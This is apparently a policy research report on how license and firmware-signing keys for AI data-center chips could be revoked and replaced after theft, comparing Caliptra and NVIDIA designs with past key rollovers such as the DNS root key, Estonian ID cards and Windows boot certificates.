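The Jetson figures don't apply to the data center chips that licensing would cover. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published how many firmware-signing keys those chips can store or revoke, and what it has published leaves some doubt about whether every product can revoke a key.

According to the H100 product brief that Petrie quotes, a component called the CEC handles key revocation and checks the firmware before letting the GPU boot. In an undated customer notice, NVIDIA describes the CEC as a separate chip that adds security features to the GPU's internal root of trust. Data center products without a CEC still have secure boot and rollback protection, but the notice says they lack key revocation and firmware attestation. NVIDIA expects the GPU's own protection to be enough for most customers, though it may not be enough for a regulator that wants to revoke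 a stolen key.

Even where the CEC is present, a determined owner may be able to bypass it. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass a separate root-of-trust chip, for example by inserting a device between that chip and the memory it checks. Key revocation in a separate chip therefore protects owners from outsiders better than it restrains owners.

NVIDIA says it added firmware revocation during its Turing and Ampere generations and a root of trust inside the GPU with Hopper. Firmware revocation may only block particular versions, without replacing the key that signed them. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that Hopper systems using its secure mode with firmware 1.8.0 or later can't return to 1.7.1 or earlier, which suggests that the company uses rollback protection on these chips.

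### From a stolen key to a burned fuse

Suppose a manufacturer learns that someone has copied elliptic-curve key 0 and ML-DSA key 0, the pair it uses to sign firmware for a Caliptra chip. The chip's rollback counter is at 7. A safe replacement would go like this:

1. The manufacturer takes key pair 1 out of storage and signs new firmware with it, numbered version 8.
2. The owner installs the firmware and fully restarts the chip. Caliptra can normally update its firmware while the machine keeps working, but it rejects a live update signed with a different key from the one used at the last full start.
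3. The chip finds pair 1 in its lists, sees that neither key is revoked, and boots. It would still accept firmware signed with pair 0.
4. Once the new firmware is running properly, it burns bit 0 in both revocation masks and raises the rollback counter to 8.
5. The owner restarts the chip again so that the changes take effect. The chip now rejects anything signed with pair 0.

Burning a fuse is permanent. According to CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification*, a write command that would change a 1 back to a 0 fails. Burning the fuses that revoke the old key before installing the new firmware could therefore disable the chip, because at the next restart it would reject the only firmware it had.

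NVIDIA's Jetson Thor keeps two copies of its boot software so that it can recover from a bad update. As a safeguard, it won't revoke a key while either copy depends on it. The owner has to update one copy, restart from it, update the other and restart again before Thor will revoke the key.

The rollback counter and the revocation masks block different kinds of firmware, as the next table shows. The thief's firmware in the table is version 50, because a thief can choose any version number.

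| State of the chip | Old firmware (pair 0, version 7) | Thief's firmware (pair 0, version 50) | New firmware (pair 1, version 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New firmware installed, no fuses burned | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Counter raised to 8, pair 0 not revoked | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Counter raised to 8, pair 0 revoked | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

Revoking pair 0 would block the old firmware even without the counter. But the manufacturer may have signed other old firmware, such as a test version without a license check, with a key that the chip still trusts. NVIDIA tells Orin customers to burn an extra fuse that turns on rollback protection, because otherwise someone could undermine a revocation by running earlier software.

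When someone has stolen only the license key, and its public half is in the firmware, the manufacturer doesn't need to revoke the firmware-signing key, which is still secure. It only has to use the counter to stop chips from going back to firmware containing the old license key. In Caliptra, however, burning a single fuse permanently turns off rollback protection, and the specification allows someone to do this after the chip has left the factory. The chip's attestation reports cover this fuse, so an issuer that demands reports could notice, but a chip for licensing would be safer if the factory made the fuse impossible to burn.

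In late-stage Caliptra documentation, the firmware is supposed to detect that a key needs revoking and burn the fuses itself, but the CHIPS Alliance guide describes that function as still in development. The guide also describes a way to test the change without burning any fuses. An electrical setting on the circuit board makes the chip skip its first working slot and use the next one, so the owner can return to the old firmware if the new version fails.

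#### Keeping the spares apart

The replacement works only if the thief doesn't also have pair 1. The manufacturer has to generate the spare keys before making the chip, because their hashes go into its fuses, and then protect the spares for the chip's whole life. If all four pairs are in one hardware security module, or on one backup, someone who copies pair 0 can probably copy the rest at the same time.

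The main Caliptra specification recommends creating LMS keys in several modules at different locations. This is especially sensible for LMS because each key contains a fixed set of one-time keys, and using one of them twice can let an attacker forge signatures. If two modules held copies of the same LMS key, both could easily use the same one-time key. But the advice would be sensible for any spare key.

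A manufacturer could also store the two secret keys in each pair separately. Caliptra requires both an elliptic-curve signature and a post-quantum signature so that a weakness in one algorithm isn't enough to forge firmware. If the secret keys are in different buildings and managed by different staff, this requirement also means a thief has to steal from both buildings.

### Replacing the top key after a theft

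A manufacturer can't rely on a stolen key to approve its replacement, because the thief can sign approvals with it too. The approval has to come from another authority that the chip already trusts.

The usual way to prepare for a stolen key is to give the chip spare keys. But if all the keys have equal powers, whoever revokes the other side's keys first controls the chip. A thief with key 0 could sign firmware that revokes keys 1, 2 and 3, and the chip would then accept only the thief's firmware. The thief could also revoke every key and make the chip permanently unusable. Microchip's *Revocation Table* gives this danger as a reason to let only authorized code change the record of revoked keys.

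CHIPS Alliance likewise says that only authorized users should be able to burn fuses, and suggests checking a signature or a shared secret before each command. But the chip's firmware makes that check, so a thief who can replace the firmware can remove it. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*, which documents another open-source root of trust, requires early boot code to lock the fuses before the owner's software runs, so a thief who can sign only software that runs after the lock can't burn them.

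Locking the fuses makes legitimate revocation harder too. Digi's finished products have write-protected revocation fuses. *Revoke Secure Boot keys on i.MX*, a guide to processors from the Dutch company NXP, describes a workaround that uses two updates. The first, signed with a different key, unlocks the fuses and burns the one that revokes the old key, and the second locks them again.

Thor has a setting that instead ranks its keys, so that the key in use can revoke only keys with lower numbers. A thief with key 0 then can't revoke key 1, but the manufacturer can use key 1 to revoke key 0. The manufacturer would start with the lowest-numbered key and give the highest-numbered keys the most protection. NVIDIA says that part of the boot software carries out the revocation. If that software also enforces the ranking, a thief who can sign a replacement for it could remove the rule. On a licensed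 AI chip, the rule should therefore be in the circuit or in permanent boot code.

Another option is to give a second organization the power to appoint a new keyholder. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes a chip that accepts a new owner's keys if either the previous owner or the chipmaker has endorsed them. If someone steals the owner's key, the chipmaker can still install a new one, but there is no higher authority to replace the chipmaker's own key if that is stolen.

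A quorum avoids having a single key at the top. Suppose a chip recognizes *n* keyholders and replaces one of them only if *k* have signed the change. If a thief has *c* of the keys, the remaining keyholders can still vote the stolen keys out, and the thief can't vote anyone out, as long as

*c* ≤ *n* − *k* and *c* < *k*

With five keyholders and a threshold of three, a thief who steals two keys can't take over, and the other three keyholders can still approve a replacement. With a threshold of four, the thief needs four keys to take over, but losing two keys would block any replacement. Petrie suggests requiring two-thirds of approved regulators to sign licenses, and a chip could apply a similar rule to changes of key. The check would have to be in permanent boot code or in the circuit, and the Caliptra and Jetson documentation doesn't describe such a check.

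NIST's guidelines, as the main CHIPS Alliance specification summarizes them, allow one exception to the need for a signature. Someone who is unmistakably present at the machine can change its keys through a secure local procedure. That is reasonable for a company repairing its own servers, but on a licensed AI chip it would let the owner replace the regulator's key, since the owner always has physical access to the chip.

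### Different keys for different batches

The benefit of Petrie's separate license keys for separate batches would depend on the number of batches. If a manufacturer changed the key every quarter and chips lasted five years, about 20 keys would be in use at once. With batches of equal size, a thief with one key could license 5% of the chips.

Giving each batch its own key is especially valuable when keys are hardwired, because the damage from a theft ends when that batch wears out, and the manufacturer can stop using the stolen key in new chips. But hardwiring, which Petrie prefers, makes batch keys more expensive. The masks that print the circuit also set the contents of mask ROM, so each new key needs at least one new mask. With fuses, the factory only has to write a different number. As a compromise, the manufacturer could hardwire several public keys and burn a fuse at the factory to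 select one for each batch, although an attacker might then try to change the selection.

Batch keys don't help much if the issuer keeps all 20 in the same module, where one intruder could use or copy every one of them. Even if only one key is stolen, someone who has the key for chips made in early 2027 will try to buy those chips, and smugglers could charge more for them. One stolen key therefore exposes only 5% of the fleet, but a thief who can choose which chips to buy may be able to run every chip they own.

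Manufacturers can split firmware-signing keys in the same way. Each release would then need 20 sets of signatures, which take little work to produce. Staff would also have to test and distribute 20 versions of the file, which gives them more chances to send the wrong one. A chip would reject firmware meant for another batch, and could keep running its previous version if it still had it.

### When the algorithm breaks

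Spare keys don't help if someone has broken the algorithm they all use. Whether the chip can switch to another algorithm depends on where it stores the code that verifies signatures.

If the license check is in firmware, as in Petrie's 2024 design, an update can change the algorithm along with the key. The manufacturer can't update the boot check this way because its code is permanent. If someone broke the RSA signatures that NVIDIA's current chips check at start-up, the company could release firmware that uses ML-DSA for every later check, but the first check would still use RSA. An attacker could forge firmware that passes the first check and omits the later ones.

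Caliptra requires two types of signature from the start, in case one is broken. If someone breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the chip will still reject firmware without a valid ML-DSA or LMS signature. The manufacturer doesn't have to act immediately, although the chip then depends on the one remaining algorithm.

ML-DSA could fail too, and fuses also record the choice between ML-DSA and LMS. Exactly one of two bits should be set, and nobody can clear a bit after burning it, so a chip set to ML-DSA can't cleanly switch to LMS. In the version with 16 slots, each slot has its own setting, so a manufacturer could put ML-DSA keys in the first slot and LMS keys in the second, then change algorithms by changing slots. It would have to plan this before the chips left the factory.

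The failure of the Rainbow signature scheme shows why a designer might want that second slot. Rainbow was a finalist in NIST's search for post-quantum signature standards, and cryptographers had been studying it since 2005. Beullens (2022), in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, showed how to work out the secret key for its smallest version, which was meant to be about as hard to break as AES-128, a standard encryption method. NIST didn't select Rainbow. If a chipmaker had already hardwired the smallest version as the only check, its chips could not have replaced it.

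LMS is a conservative choice because it depends only on the security of a hash function, but each key can produce only a limited number of signatures. With Caliptra's settings, the limit is 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, which is plenty for firmware releases. But Petrie's 2025 design needs about 23,000 license signatures a second, which would use up a key in less than two seconds. The issuer could instead collect requests for a minute, put them in a hash tree and sign only the root, so that a key would last about 23 days. Each security block would then have to check that a license is in the tree, which adds to a circuit that Petrie wants to keep small.

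The mix of security blocks that Petrie proposes would limit the damage, because someone who breaks the algorithm in one type still has to get past the others. The mix also gives some protection against key theft if the issuer keeps a separate license key for each type. But it doesn't repair the broken blocks, and a second break years later could leave too few secure blocks to stop the chip.

### Revoking a chip's certificate

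With a device identity key, the chip does the signing and other machines check the signatures. If someone extracts the key from one chip, the manufacturer marks that chip's certificate as revoked. When a verifier receives an attestation report signed with that key, it looks up the certificate through an online query or in a downloaded list and rejects the report. Revocation doesn't change the chip itself, which still boots, computes and signs reports. A verifier that skips the lookup or has an old list will still accept those reports.

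Revoking a certificate is therefore quick, and it works even if the chip's owner refuses every update. It may also be reversible. NVIDIA's compatibility matrix mentions a CERTHOLD status for the files of reference measurements that verifiers use. In standard certificate systems, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can later lift, which is useful when evidence of a theft is uncertain.

Revoking a chip's certificate stops the chip from computing only if the owner needs a valid report for something, such as a new license. An issuer that requires attestation could refuse to renew the license, and the chip would stop when the current one ran out. An owner who also had a stolen license key could ignore the refusal.

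An innocent owner may find it hard to restore a chip's identity. Caliptra derives the identity key from a secret in the fuses, and the key's certificate doesn't expire until 9999. The main CHIPS Alliance specification calls this identity non-renewable, but provides a second identity that the owner can change by burning random data into two spare sets of fuses. After a restart, the chip has a new key, which a thief with only the factory secret can't work out.

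The chip uses its factory identity to certify the new key, so a thief who has stolen that identity could certify a key on another machine in the same way. The Caliptra specification therefore tells owners to register the new key through a procedure that an impostor can't interfere with, and afterwards to trust only that key. It also tells them to keep their own list of accepted keys, because Caliptra has no service for revoking the new certificates individually. If the owner is the suspect, the license issuer would have to supervise the registration and keep the list.

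Replacing the manufacturer's certification key can be easier, even though its theft affects many more chips. The chips' own identity keys are still secret, so the manufacturer can certify them again with a new key, provided it has reliable records of which public keys belong to real chips. A Caliptra chip doesn't itself use its factory certificate, so verifiers can download the new one from a server. The specification recommends storing the certificate's signature in fuses, which would still hold the old signature, and verifiers would need to know to ignore it.

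## Changing keys across a fleet of millions

Moving one chip to a new key takes an update, a restart or two and sometimes a burned fuse, if the chip's owner cooperates. With a million chips, owners can't restart them all at once, some updates will fail, and the stolen key keeps working on every chip that hasn't been moved yet.

The procedure below is inferred from Petrie's designs and the chip documentation, and the costs use round, assumed numbers. The practical evidence comes from key replacements in four other systems: the signing key at the top of the internet's naming system, Estonia's identity cards, the certificates that Windows PCs check at start-up, and phone SIMs from the company Kigen.

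### How many chips there are, and who has them

In October 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold four million Hopper GPUs in total and had already shipped six million Blackwells. He expected shipments of Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, to reach 20 million by the end of 2026. Those figures count a Blackwell package as two GPUs because it contains two pieces of silicon. If the forecast was right, the three generations total about 14 million packages, some of them already retired. This total excludes Google's and Amazon's own AI chips.

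A few companies own a large share of the chips. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Hopper GPUs in 2024, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000 and Google 169,000. That is more than a million chips in one year, and all four companies employ staff to update their servers. The rest belong to smaller cloud companies, universities, governments and resellers' customers, and finding those owners would take much longer.

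The fleet is also young. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the stock of NVIDIA computing power doubles every 10 months. At that rate, the chips already installed at the time of a theft would make up half of the computing power 10 months later and about 19% after two years. Even if a manufacturer could only put a new key in new chips, the share of computing power that relied on the stolen key would shrink. But the old chips would still have that key, and Epoch AI's figures indicate that a generation stays useful for the most advanced AI work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor comes out.

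### The order of work

Suppose someone has copied a license key whose public half is in the chips' firmware, and the firmware-signing key is safe. The issuer and the manufacturer would go through these steps:

1. Find the chips that trust the stolen key. The issuer collects attestation reports, sorts the chips by model, firmware version and key batch, and compares the total with its license records.
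2. Create the new key, using equipment and staff that the thief is unlikely to have reached.
3. Put the new public key in a firmware update and test it on a sample that includes every chip model, server type and old firmware version in the fleet. The odds are the same as for random inspections, so a sample of 3,000 would probably reveal a fault that affects one chip in a thousand.
4. Distribute the update in waves, starting with perhaps 1% of the fleet, along with licenses signed with the new key.
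5. Ask each updated chip for an attestation report and check its firmware version.
6. On chips that pass, revoke the old key by raising the rollback counter, and ask for a second report to confirm the counter's new value.
7. Stop signing licenses with the old key on an announced date. Chips that haven't moved will halt when their current licenses run out.

The restart in the fourth step can leave honest owners without working chips, because in Petrie's 2024 design it erases the rest of the current license. If the new firmware accepts only licenses signed with the new key, it will also reject any old licenses the owner had in reserve. An owner who restarts a server on Friday evening without a new license may have no working chips until Monday. The issuer should therefore deliver the new licenses first, one for each planned restart. Rejecting old licenses also has a benefit, because chips that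 have moved to the new key can no longer use stockpiled licenses, whether genuine or forged.

Confirmation has to come before revocation so that owners can go back to the old firmware if the new version has a fault. Dishonest owners can go back too, so revocation should follow within days, not months.

If the thief has the firmware-signing key, the sixth step also requires burning a fuse. Theft of the manufacturer's certification key is the easiest to handle at this scale, because the chips can keep running throughout.

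### While both keys work

For some weeks, part of the fleet will trust the old key and part the new one, so the issuer will have to sign licenses with both. During this overlap, a license forged with the old key will still work on any chip that hasn't switched to the new one. But ending the overlap early would stop the chips of honest owners who are slow to update, whose updates failed, or who don't want to interrupt a long training run.

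The table shows the trade-off for a fleet of one million chips, assuming that a stopped chip takes a week to get running again and costs its owner $3 an hour until then. The pace of updates is invented, but the measured replacements described below also started fast and took a long time to finish.

| Overlap ends after | Chips moved by then | Honest chips stopped | Cost of the stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
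| 2 weeks | 90% | 100,000 | $50 million |
| 4 weeks | 97% | 30,000 | $15 million |
| 8 weeks | 99% | 10,000 | $5 million |
| 12 weeks | 99.7% | 3,000 | $1.5 million |

Waiting from week 2 to week 4 saves owners about $35 million, while waiting from week 8 to week 12 saves only $3.5 million. Whether the later wait is worthwhile depends on what the thief can do during those four weeks.

If a license key is stolen, a longer overlap between the old and new keys gives the thief more customers, because any owner who hasn't switched to the new key can buy forged licenses. It also makes forgeries harder to spot, because the issuer is still signing genuine licenses with the stolen key. It makes little difference to the thief's own chips, which the thief won't update anyway.

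If someone steals a firmware-signing key, every chip that hasn't switched to a new key is vulnerable. I expect a manufacturer would accept more stopped chips in that case, and most owners would probably agree once they understood the risk.

### Licenses that force an update

Publishing an update and asking owners to install it is enough for some purposes. Petrie and Aarne point out that if chips only report on how their owners use them, the report will show which version each chip is running, and whoever reads it can object. A voluntary update is not enough if every chip has to follow the new rules, because owners who dislike the rules can ignore it.

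Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that each license name a minimum firmware version. A chip stops if it has gone too long without a license or if its firmware is older than that minimum. Licenses and updates can arrive by any channel, so this also works for chips with no internet connection. A stopped chip must still be able to install firmware, or its owner could not update it to get it running again.

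Requiring updated firmware for license renewal is most useful when the firmware-signing key has been stolen. The license key is still secure, so the issuer can renew licenses only for chips running firmware that revokes the stolen key. If the license key itself is stolen, the issuer gets much the same effect by signing only with the new key, because old firmware can't verify the new licenses. The rule doesn't force a thief to update in either case. A thief with the license key can forge licenses that specify an old firmware version, and a thief with the firmware-signing key can remove the license check.

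An owner can delay a firmware update for at most the length of the chip's license. If a chip gets a three-month license on March 1 and the manufacturer releases new firmware on March 2, the owner can ignore the update until the end of May. If renewals of three-month licenses are spread evenly over the year, a third of the chips need renewal each month and the average permitted delay is six weeks. With Petrie's example license of 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the longest delay for a chip in constant use is just under a week.

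A license measured in clock cycles lasts longer if the chip is sometimes idle. A three-month allowance lasts six months on a chip that runs half the time, and an owner who expects an unwelcome update could save up cycles. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to limit this. A secure clock in the chip would solve the problem, since the license could then expire on a fixed date.

Shorter licenses have to be delivered more often. A million chips need 4 million licenses a year if each lasts three months, and 52 million if each lasts a week. Frequent deliveries are especially inconvenient for data centers that don't allow outside connections. For these, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, which are links whose hardware can carry data in only one direction, so licenses can come in but no data can leave.

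Aarne and Petrie describe another arrangement, in which the firmware itself expires. Each version would last about three months, or perhaps one month at first, while bugs are likely, and a chip would lock down when its firmware expired. The whole fleet would stop if the next version weren't ready, so they would let some of the parties who approve updates sign an extension for the current version. After a key theft, an extension would also give the thief more time, and a party could secretly sign one for its own data centers, whose chips couldn't detect that a newer version existed.

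They also note that whoever updates last has an advantage. A state could wait until everyone else had installed the new rules, and then be the only one still able to break them until it updated too.

### What a re-keying costs

Suppose an operator could rent out each chip for $3 an hour, and the update takes each chip out of service for two hours. For one million chips, the lost time costs

1,000,000 × 2 × $3 = $6 million

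Suppose also that the update permanently disables 0.1% of the chips, and each costs $30,000 to replace:

1,000,000 × 0.001 × $30,000 = $30 million

The two costs are equal when the update disables 0.02% of the chips, or 200 in a million. Above that rate, the manufacturer saves more by preventing failures than by making the update faster, so a second restart or another hour of checks is worth the added time if it keeps chips from failing.

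Updating the chips in waves helps for the same reason. If the manufacturer starts with 10,000 chips and the update disables 0.1% of them, about 10 chips fail, at a cost of $300,000. Staff can then stop the update and fix the fault before it reaches the other 990,000 chips.

The example leaves out staff time and assumes each chip works alone. Large training runs use thousands of chips that must stay synchronized, so restarting a few can hold up the rest. Leaving a cluster of 100,000 chips idle for an hour costs another $300,000 at the same rental price. Operators would probably prefer to save the state of the run and restart the whole cluster together, which is hard to reconcile with changing keys in small waves.

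Even so, $36 million is only 0.12% of the $30 billion that the million chips cost. At these prices, the risk of a mistake that disables far more than one chip in a thousand is a stronger reason to delay re-keying than the expense.

### Two changes of the internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into network addresses. The DNSSEC extension adds signatures to the answers, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key, which the nonprofit ICANN manages. The computers that look up addresses for users are called resolvers. A resolver that checks signatures stores the root's public key, much as a chip would store the license issuer's. If it has only an outdated key, it will reject genuine answers.

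ICANN changes the root key in stages. It publishes the new public key alongside the old one, and a resolver that sees the new key validly signed for 30 days adds it to the keys it trusts. ICANN later starts signing with the new key and then revokes the old one. The 30-day wait gives ICANN time to notice and react if a thief uses a stolen root key to introduce a key of their own.

#### The first change was a year late

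According to Wessels's *KSK Rollover Post-Analysis*, ICANN created the new key in October 2016, published it in July 2017 and planned to start using it that October. On September 27, about two weeks before the planned change, ICANN postponed it. It began using the new key on October 11, 2018, revoked the old one in January 2019 and removed it from the root's records in March. The operation took 29 months. Müller, Thomas and colleagues note in *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* that this was the first replacement since the root key came into use eight years earlier.

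ICANN postponed the change because it couldn't tell how many resolvers were ready. Some resolvers had recently begun reporting which root keys they trusted. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) notes that these reports came from a small share of resolvers and often contradicted each other. Some reports listed keys that the root had never used. Some resolvers seemed to have the new key at one time and only the old key at another, perhaps because several resolvers shared one network address. The extra year gave staff time to interpret the reports and to contact software developers who hadn't added the new key and operators who apparently weren't using it.

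*Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018), by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes two measurements of how the key change affected users. One tested which keys users' resolvers trusted, to predict how many people would lose service. The other counted users behind resolvers that check signatures, to estimate afterwards how many had lost it. A chip issuer could similarly predict failures from attestation reports and then count the chips that stop requesting licenses.

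ICANN reported in October 2018 that it had found no significant number of users with lasting problems after the key change, and that operators had quickly fixed the few failures. It had agreed in advance to go back to the old key if the change was still harming more than 0.5% of internet users after 72 hours, but the harm stayed far below that threshold.

Wessels (2019) reported in *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that requests for the root's keys later rose unexpectedly to 75 times their earlier level and made up about 7% of all traffic at the root servers run by Verisign, an internet infrastructure company. The surge ended only around the time ICANN removed the old key. License servers could face something similar. If a million chips failed a check and each retried once a minute, the servers would receive almost 17,000 requests a second when honest owners most needed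 a response.

#### The second change

APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) gives the root key's intended life as about five years, and Wessels and Arends say the original plan was to change it every three years. The second change came after eight years. The pandemic interrupted the in-person ceremonies at which staff use the key. ICANN created a replacement in 2023 but had to abandon it because the manufacturer was ending support for the hardware security modules that held it. A license issuer should check how long its modules will be supported before it creates a key for chips that will run for five years.

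ICANN created the next DNS root key in 2024 and published it in the root's records in January 2025. According to IANA's official timetable, *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, resolvers could start trusting the new key on February 10, 2025, and it replaced the old one on October 11, 2026. During the 20 months between those dates, ICANN could have switched early if someone had stolen the old key. Chip firmware could contain a spare license key for the same reason. After a theft, chips with that firmware would already recognize the replacement, and the issuer would only have to make them stop trusting the old key.

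After about 500 days, more than 95% of the DNS resolvers that send reports had the new key, almost the same curve as in the first key change. But about 3.5% of the reporting resolvers still listed the original key, more than seven years after ICANN revoked it. This does little harm because nobody is known to have stolen that key. If 3.5% of a fleet of a million chips likewise kept a stolen key, 35,000 chips would still accept the thief's signatures.

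ICANN said the October key change went as planned, although it had received reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. The old key is due to be revoked on January 11, 2027.

*ASUS missed the key* (Niiranen, 2026) describes one of those failures. Niiranen tested a year-old ASUS router the day after the change. It had the latest official firmware, which trusted only the old key even though ASUS had released it on August 31, 2026, 19 months after the new key appeared in the root's records. The owner lost service despite having installed every update. Volunteers who maintain an alternative version of the router's software had added the new key in February.

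The failure was also hard to recognize. Reddit's main page loaded through the router, but its images didn't, because they come from addresses that the router failed to look up. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German newsletter report, explains that resolvers can keep the old list of keys for up to two days, so failures may appear late. It also mentions an administrator whose mail servers, running Ubuntu 22.04 or older, could no longer look up signed domains and left email undelivered. An hour-long test of updated chips could miss faults like these. Each wave should run at least until the chips have renewed a license and restarted.

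ICANN's next key change will also replace the algorithm. According to Domain Brief, ICANN plans to create an ECDSA key in 2027 and retire the RSA key in 2029. It is allowing about two years even though it has already had two rehearsals.

### Identity cards, Windows PCs and SIMs

Estonia had to change keys much faster. Its identity cards contain secret keys that people use to sign documents and log in to government services. On August 30, 2017, researchers warned the authorities that the chips in about 800,000 cards generated weak RSA keys, so an attacker could compute a card's secret key from its public one. The researchers estimated that this would cost tens of thousands of dollars per card.

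The government announced the problem on September 5 but let people keep using their cards while it prepared an update. The chips also supported elliptic-curve keys, so cardholders could switch algorithms online or at a police office without getting a new card. On November 3, after the researchers had published their method, the government suspended the certificates of about 760,000 cards. Demand overloaded the update service, and for a time the authorities reserved it for people who needed their cards for work, such as doctors.

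By the deadline of March 31, 2018, people had renewed about 494,000 cards, including 94% of those in electronic use, according to the authorities. Most of the remaining 300,000 or so belonged to people who never used the electronic functions. The two-month overlap was easier to justify than it would be for a copied license key, because an attacker had to pay for a separate attack on each card, while someone with a copied license key can keep forging licenses without paying for another attack.

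Microsoft's replacement is far larger and involves no theft. Windows PCs check the signature on their start-up software using certificates stored in the PC's firmware. The certificates Microsoft issued in 2011 expired between June and October 2026, and the company began installing replacements through Windows Update in 2024. Part of the change needs a signature from the PC's manufacturer, so Microsoft had to collect signatures from many companies. PCs that miss the update still start, but they can't receive later security fixes for their start-up software. PCs on unsupported versions of Windows don't get the new certificates through Windows Update.

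Revoking the old certificates has been harder than adding the new ones, and Microsoft has been much more cautious about it. In 2023, malware called BlackLotus got past the start-up check by loading an old Microsoft program that had a security flaw and a valid signature. Microsoft released a way to block such programs but left it off by default, because turning it on would stop older recovery drives and installation disks from working.

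Kigen supplies software for eSIMs, which are SIMs that can download a phone company's settings. In July 2025 the research company Security Explorations announced that it had broken into one of Kigen's eSIMs and extracted the secret key that proves the card is genuine. With that one key, it could download phone companies' confidential settings in readable form. The researchers started with physical access to the card and a test mode whose keys were public. Kigen, which says its technology is in more than two billion SIMs, sent out a software patch, and the industry's standards body restricted the test mode.

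The patch fixed the vulnerability in other cards but couldn't make the extracted key secret again, so the phone companies' servers also had to stop accepting the card's certificate. If identity keys were stolen from AI chips, the chips would likewise need a patch, and the machines that check their reports would have to stop accepting the stolen keys' certificates.

| Replacement | Scale | Duration | Left behind | What broke |
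|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS root key, first change | Resolvers worldwide that check signatures | 29 months | About 3.5% of reporting resolvers still list the old key | Few lookups, then a flood of requests |
| DNS root key, second change | The same | About two and a half years, ending January 2027 | Under 5% of reporting resolvers after 500 days | Some routers and mail servers |
| Estonian identity cards | About 800,000 cards | Seven months | About 300,000 cards, mostly unused online | The update service, under heavy demand |
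| Windows start-up certificates | Most Windows PCs | More than two years | PCs on unsupported versions of Windows | Revocation stops older recovery media |
| Kigen eSIMs | Over two billion SIMs use Kigen's technology | Patch available by July 2025 | No public figure | Confidentiality of phone companies' settings |

### What would differ in a data center

Large data centers should be quicker to update than any of these systems. ICANN doesn't know who runs most resolvers, and Estonia had to persuade hundreds of thousands of people to update. A license issuer would already have a list of chips and their owners, and a handful of companies could update most of the fleet with their own staff. Attestation reports are also better evidence than the reports that confused ICANN in 2017, because each is signed and comes from an identifiable chip.

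Data centers lose more from a restart, however. A resolver or an identity card is out of use for minutes at most, while a restart during a training run can idle thousands of expensive chips. An operator in the middle of a month-long run will ask for an extension, and if the issuer grants one to everyone who asks, the overlap will last as long as the longest run.

The ASUS case applies directly to data centers. Their owners often get firmware from the company that built the server, which tests and repackages the chip manufacturer's releases. An owner who installs everything the server company offers could still miss the new key. Before announcing a cutoff date, the issuer should therefore test the packages that owners actually receive.

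The durations of these changes are less applicable to chips. ICANN and Microsoft took years because they had the time, and a published spare key or a practiced team would make an emergency change much faster. Estonia's seven months are probably a better guide to an emergency, although the overlap between old and new keys lasted only two months, and most of the remaining time was spent on cards that no longer worked electronically.

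The biggest difference is that owners of chips running on forged licenses have a reason not to update. Their chips work until they install the update, whereas a resolver with an outdated key fails, so its users complain and someone fixes it.

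## Chips that will never receive the update

A chip that misses a re-keying keeps accepting the old key. How much this matters depends on why the chip missed the update. Some chips are in data centers with no outside connection, and their owners would gladly install the update. Others are in a warehouse or in racks that nobody maintains. The rest belong to people who want the old key to keep working because they have licenses that a thief signed with it.

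The smuggling figures below are estimates from court cases, journalism and trade statistics. Today's smuggled chips don't need licenses, so they are only a proxy for the chips a future scheme would fail to reach. The key designs are mostly extrapolations from published chip proposals, and the historical cases come from video copy protection.

### Chips behind an air gap

An air-gapped chip is on a network with no outside connection. Under Petrie's 2024 design, no data has to leave the building once the owner has sent the issuer a list of device IDs. A courier can bring in new firmware and licenses on a drive, or a one-way link can deliver them. The chip checks the signatures itself, so it would reject an update that a dishonest courier had altered, though the courier could still delay the delivery.

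Re-keying also requires some outbound traffic. The issuer wants attestation reports before and after it revokes the old key, and an inbound-only link can't carry them. The 2025 design requires more outbound data, because the issuer can't sign a license until it has the latest random number from each security block. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 KB, so 10,000 chips would send 1.6 GB, which fits on a memory stick.

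The owner of a secret facility may still object, because nobody can tell by looking whether a 128-bit number is random or contains encrypted secrets. Petrie lists preventing such leaks among his security goals. His counter-based variant would help, because the issuer can calculate each block's next number itself. But an intruder at the issuer could then calculate the numbers too, and sign years of licenses in advance.

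If the usual channel fails, Petrie suggests using satellite links or carrying storage devices by hand. A site with week-long licenses and a weekly courier needs a reserve of licenses, because it would otherwise halt the first time the courier was late.

### Lost and neglected chips

A chip forgotten in storage does no harm while it is off. If an honest owner finds it in 2029, it won't run until they install current firmware and get a new license. They can do this only if the manufacturer still offers a version of that firmware signed with a key the old chip accepts.

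A chip that never receives the update becomes dangerous if someone else acquires it. A person with a license key stolen in 2027 would pay extra for a chip that still accepts it, and creditors selling a bankrupt company's chips may not ask why a buyer prefers old firmware. The issuer could make updating a condition of resale by registering a chip to its new owner only after the seller sends an attestation report showing the new firmware and rollback counter.

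### How many chips are already in hostile hands

NVIDIA's Jensen Huang said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he said he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Nobody knows exactly how many chips have been smuggled to China. The most detailed public estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts for more than one. The median estimate for the number of physical chips is about 466,000. They would make up roughly a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

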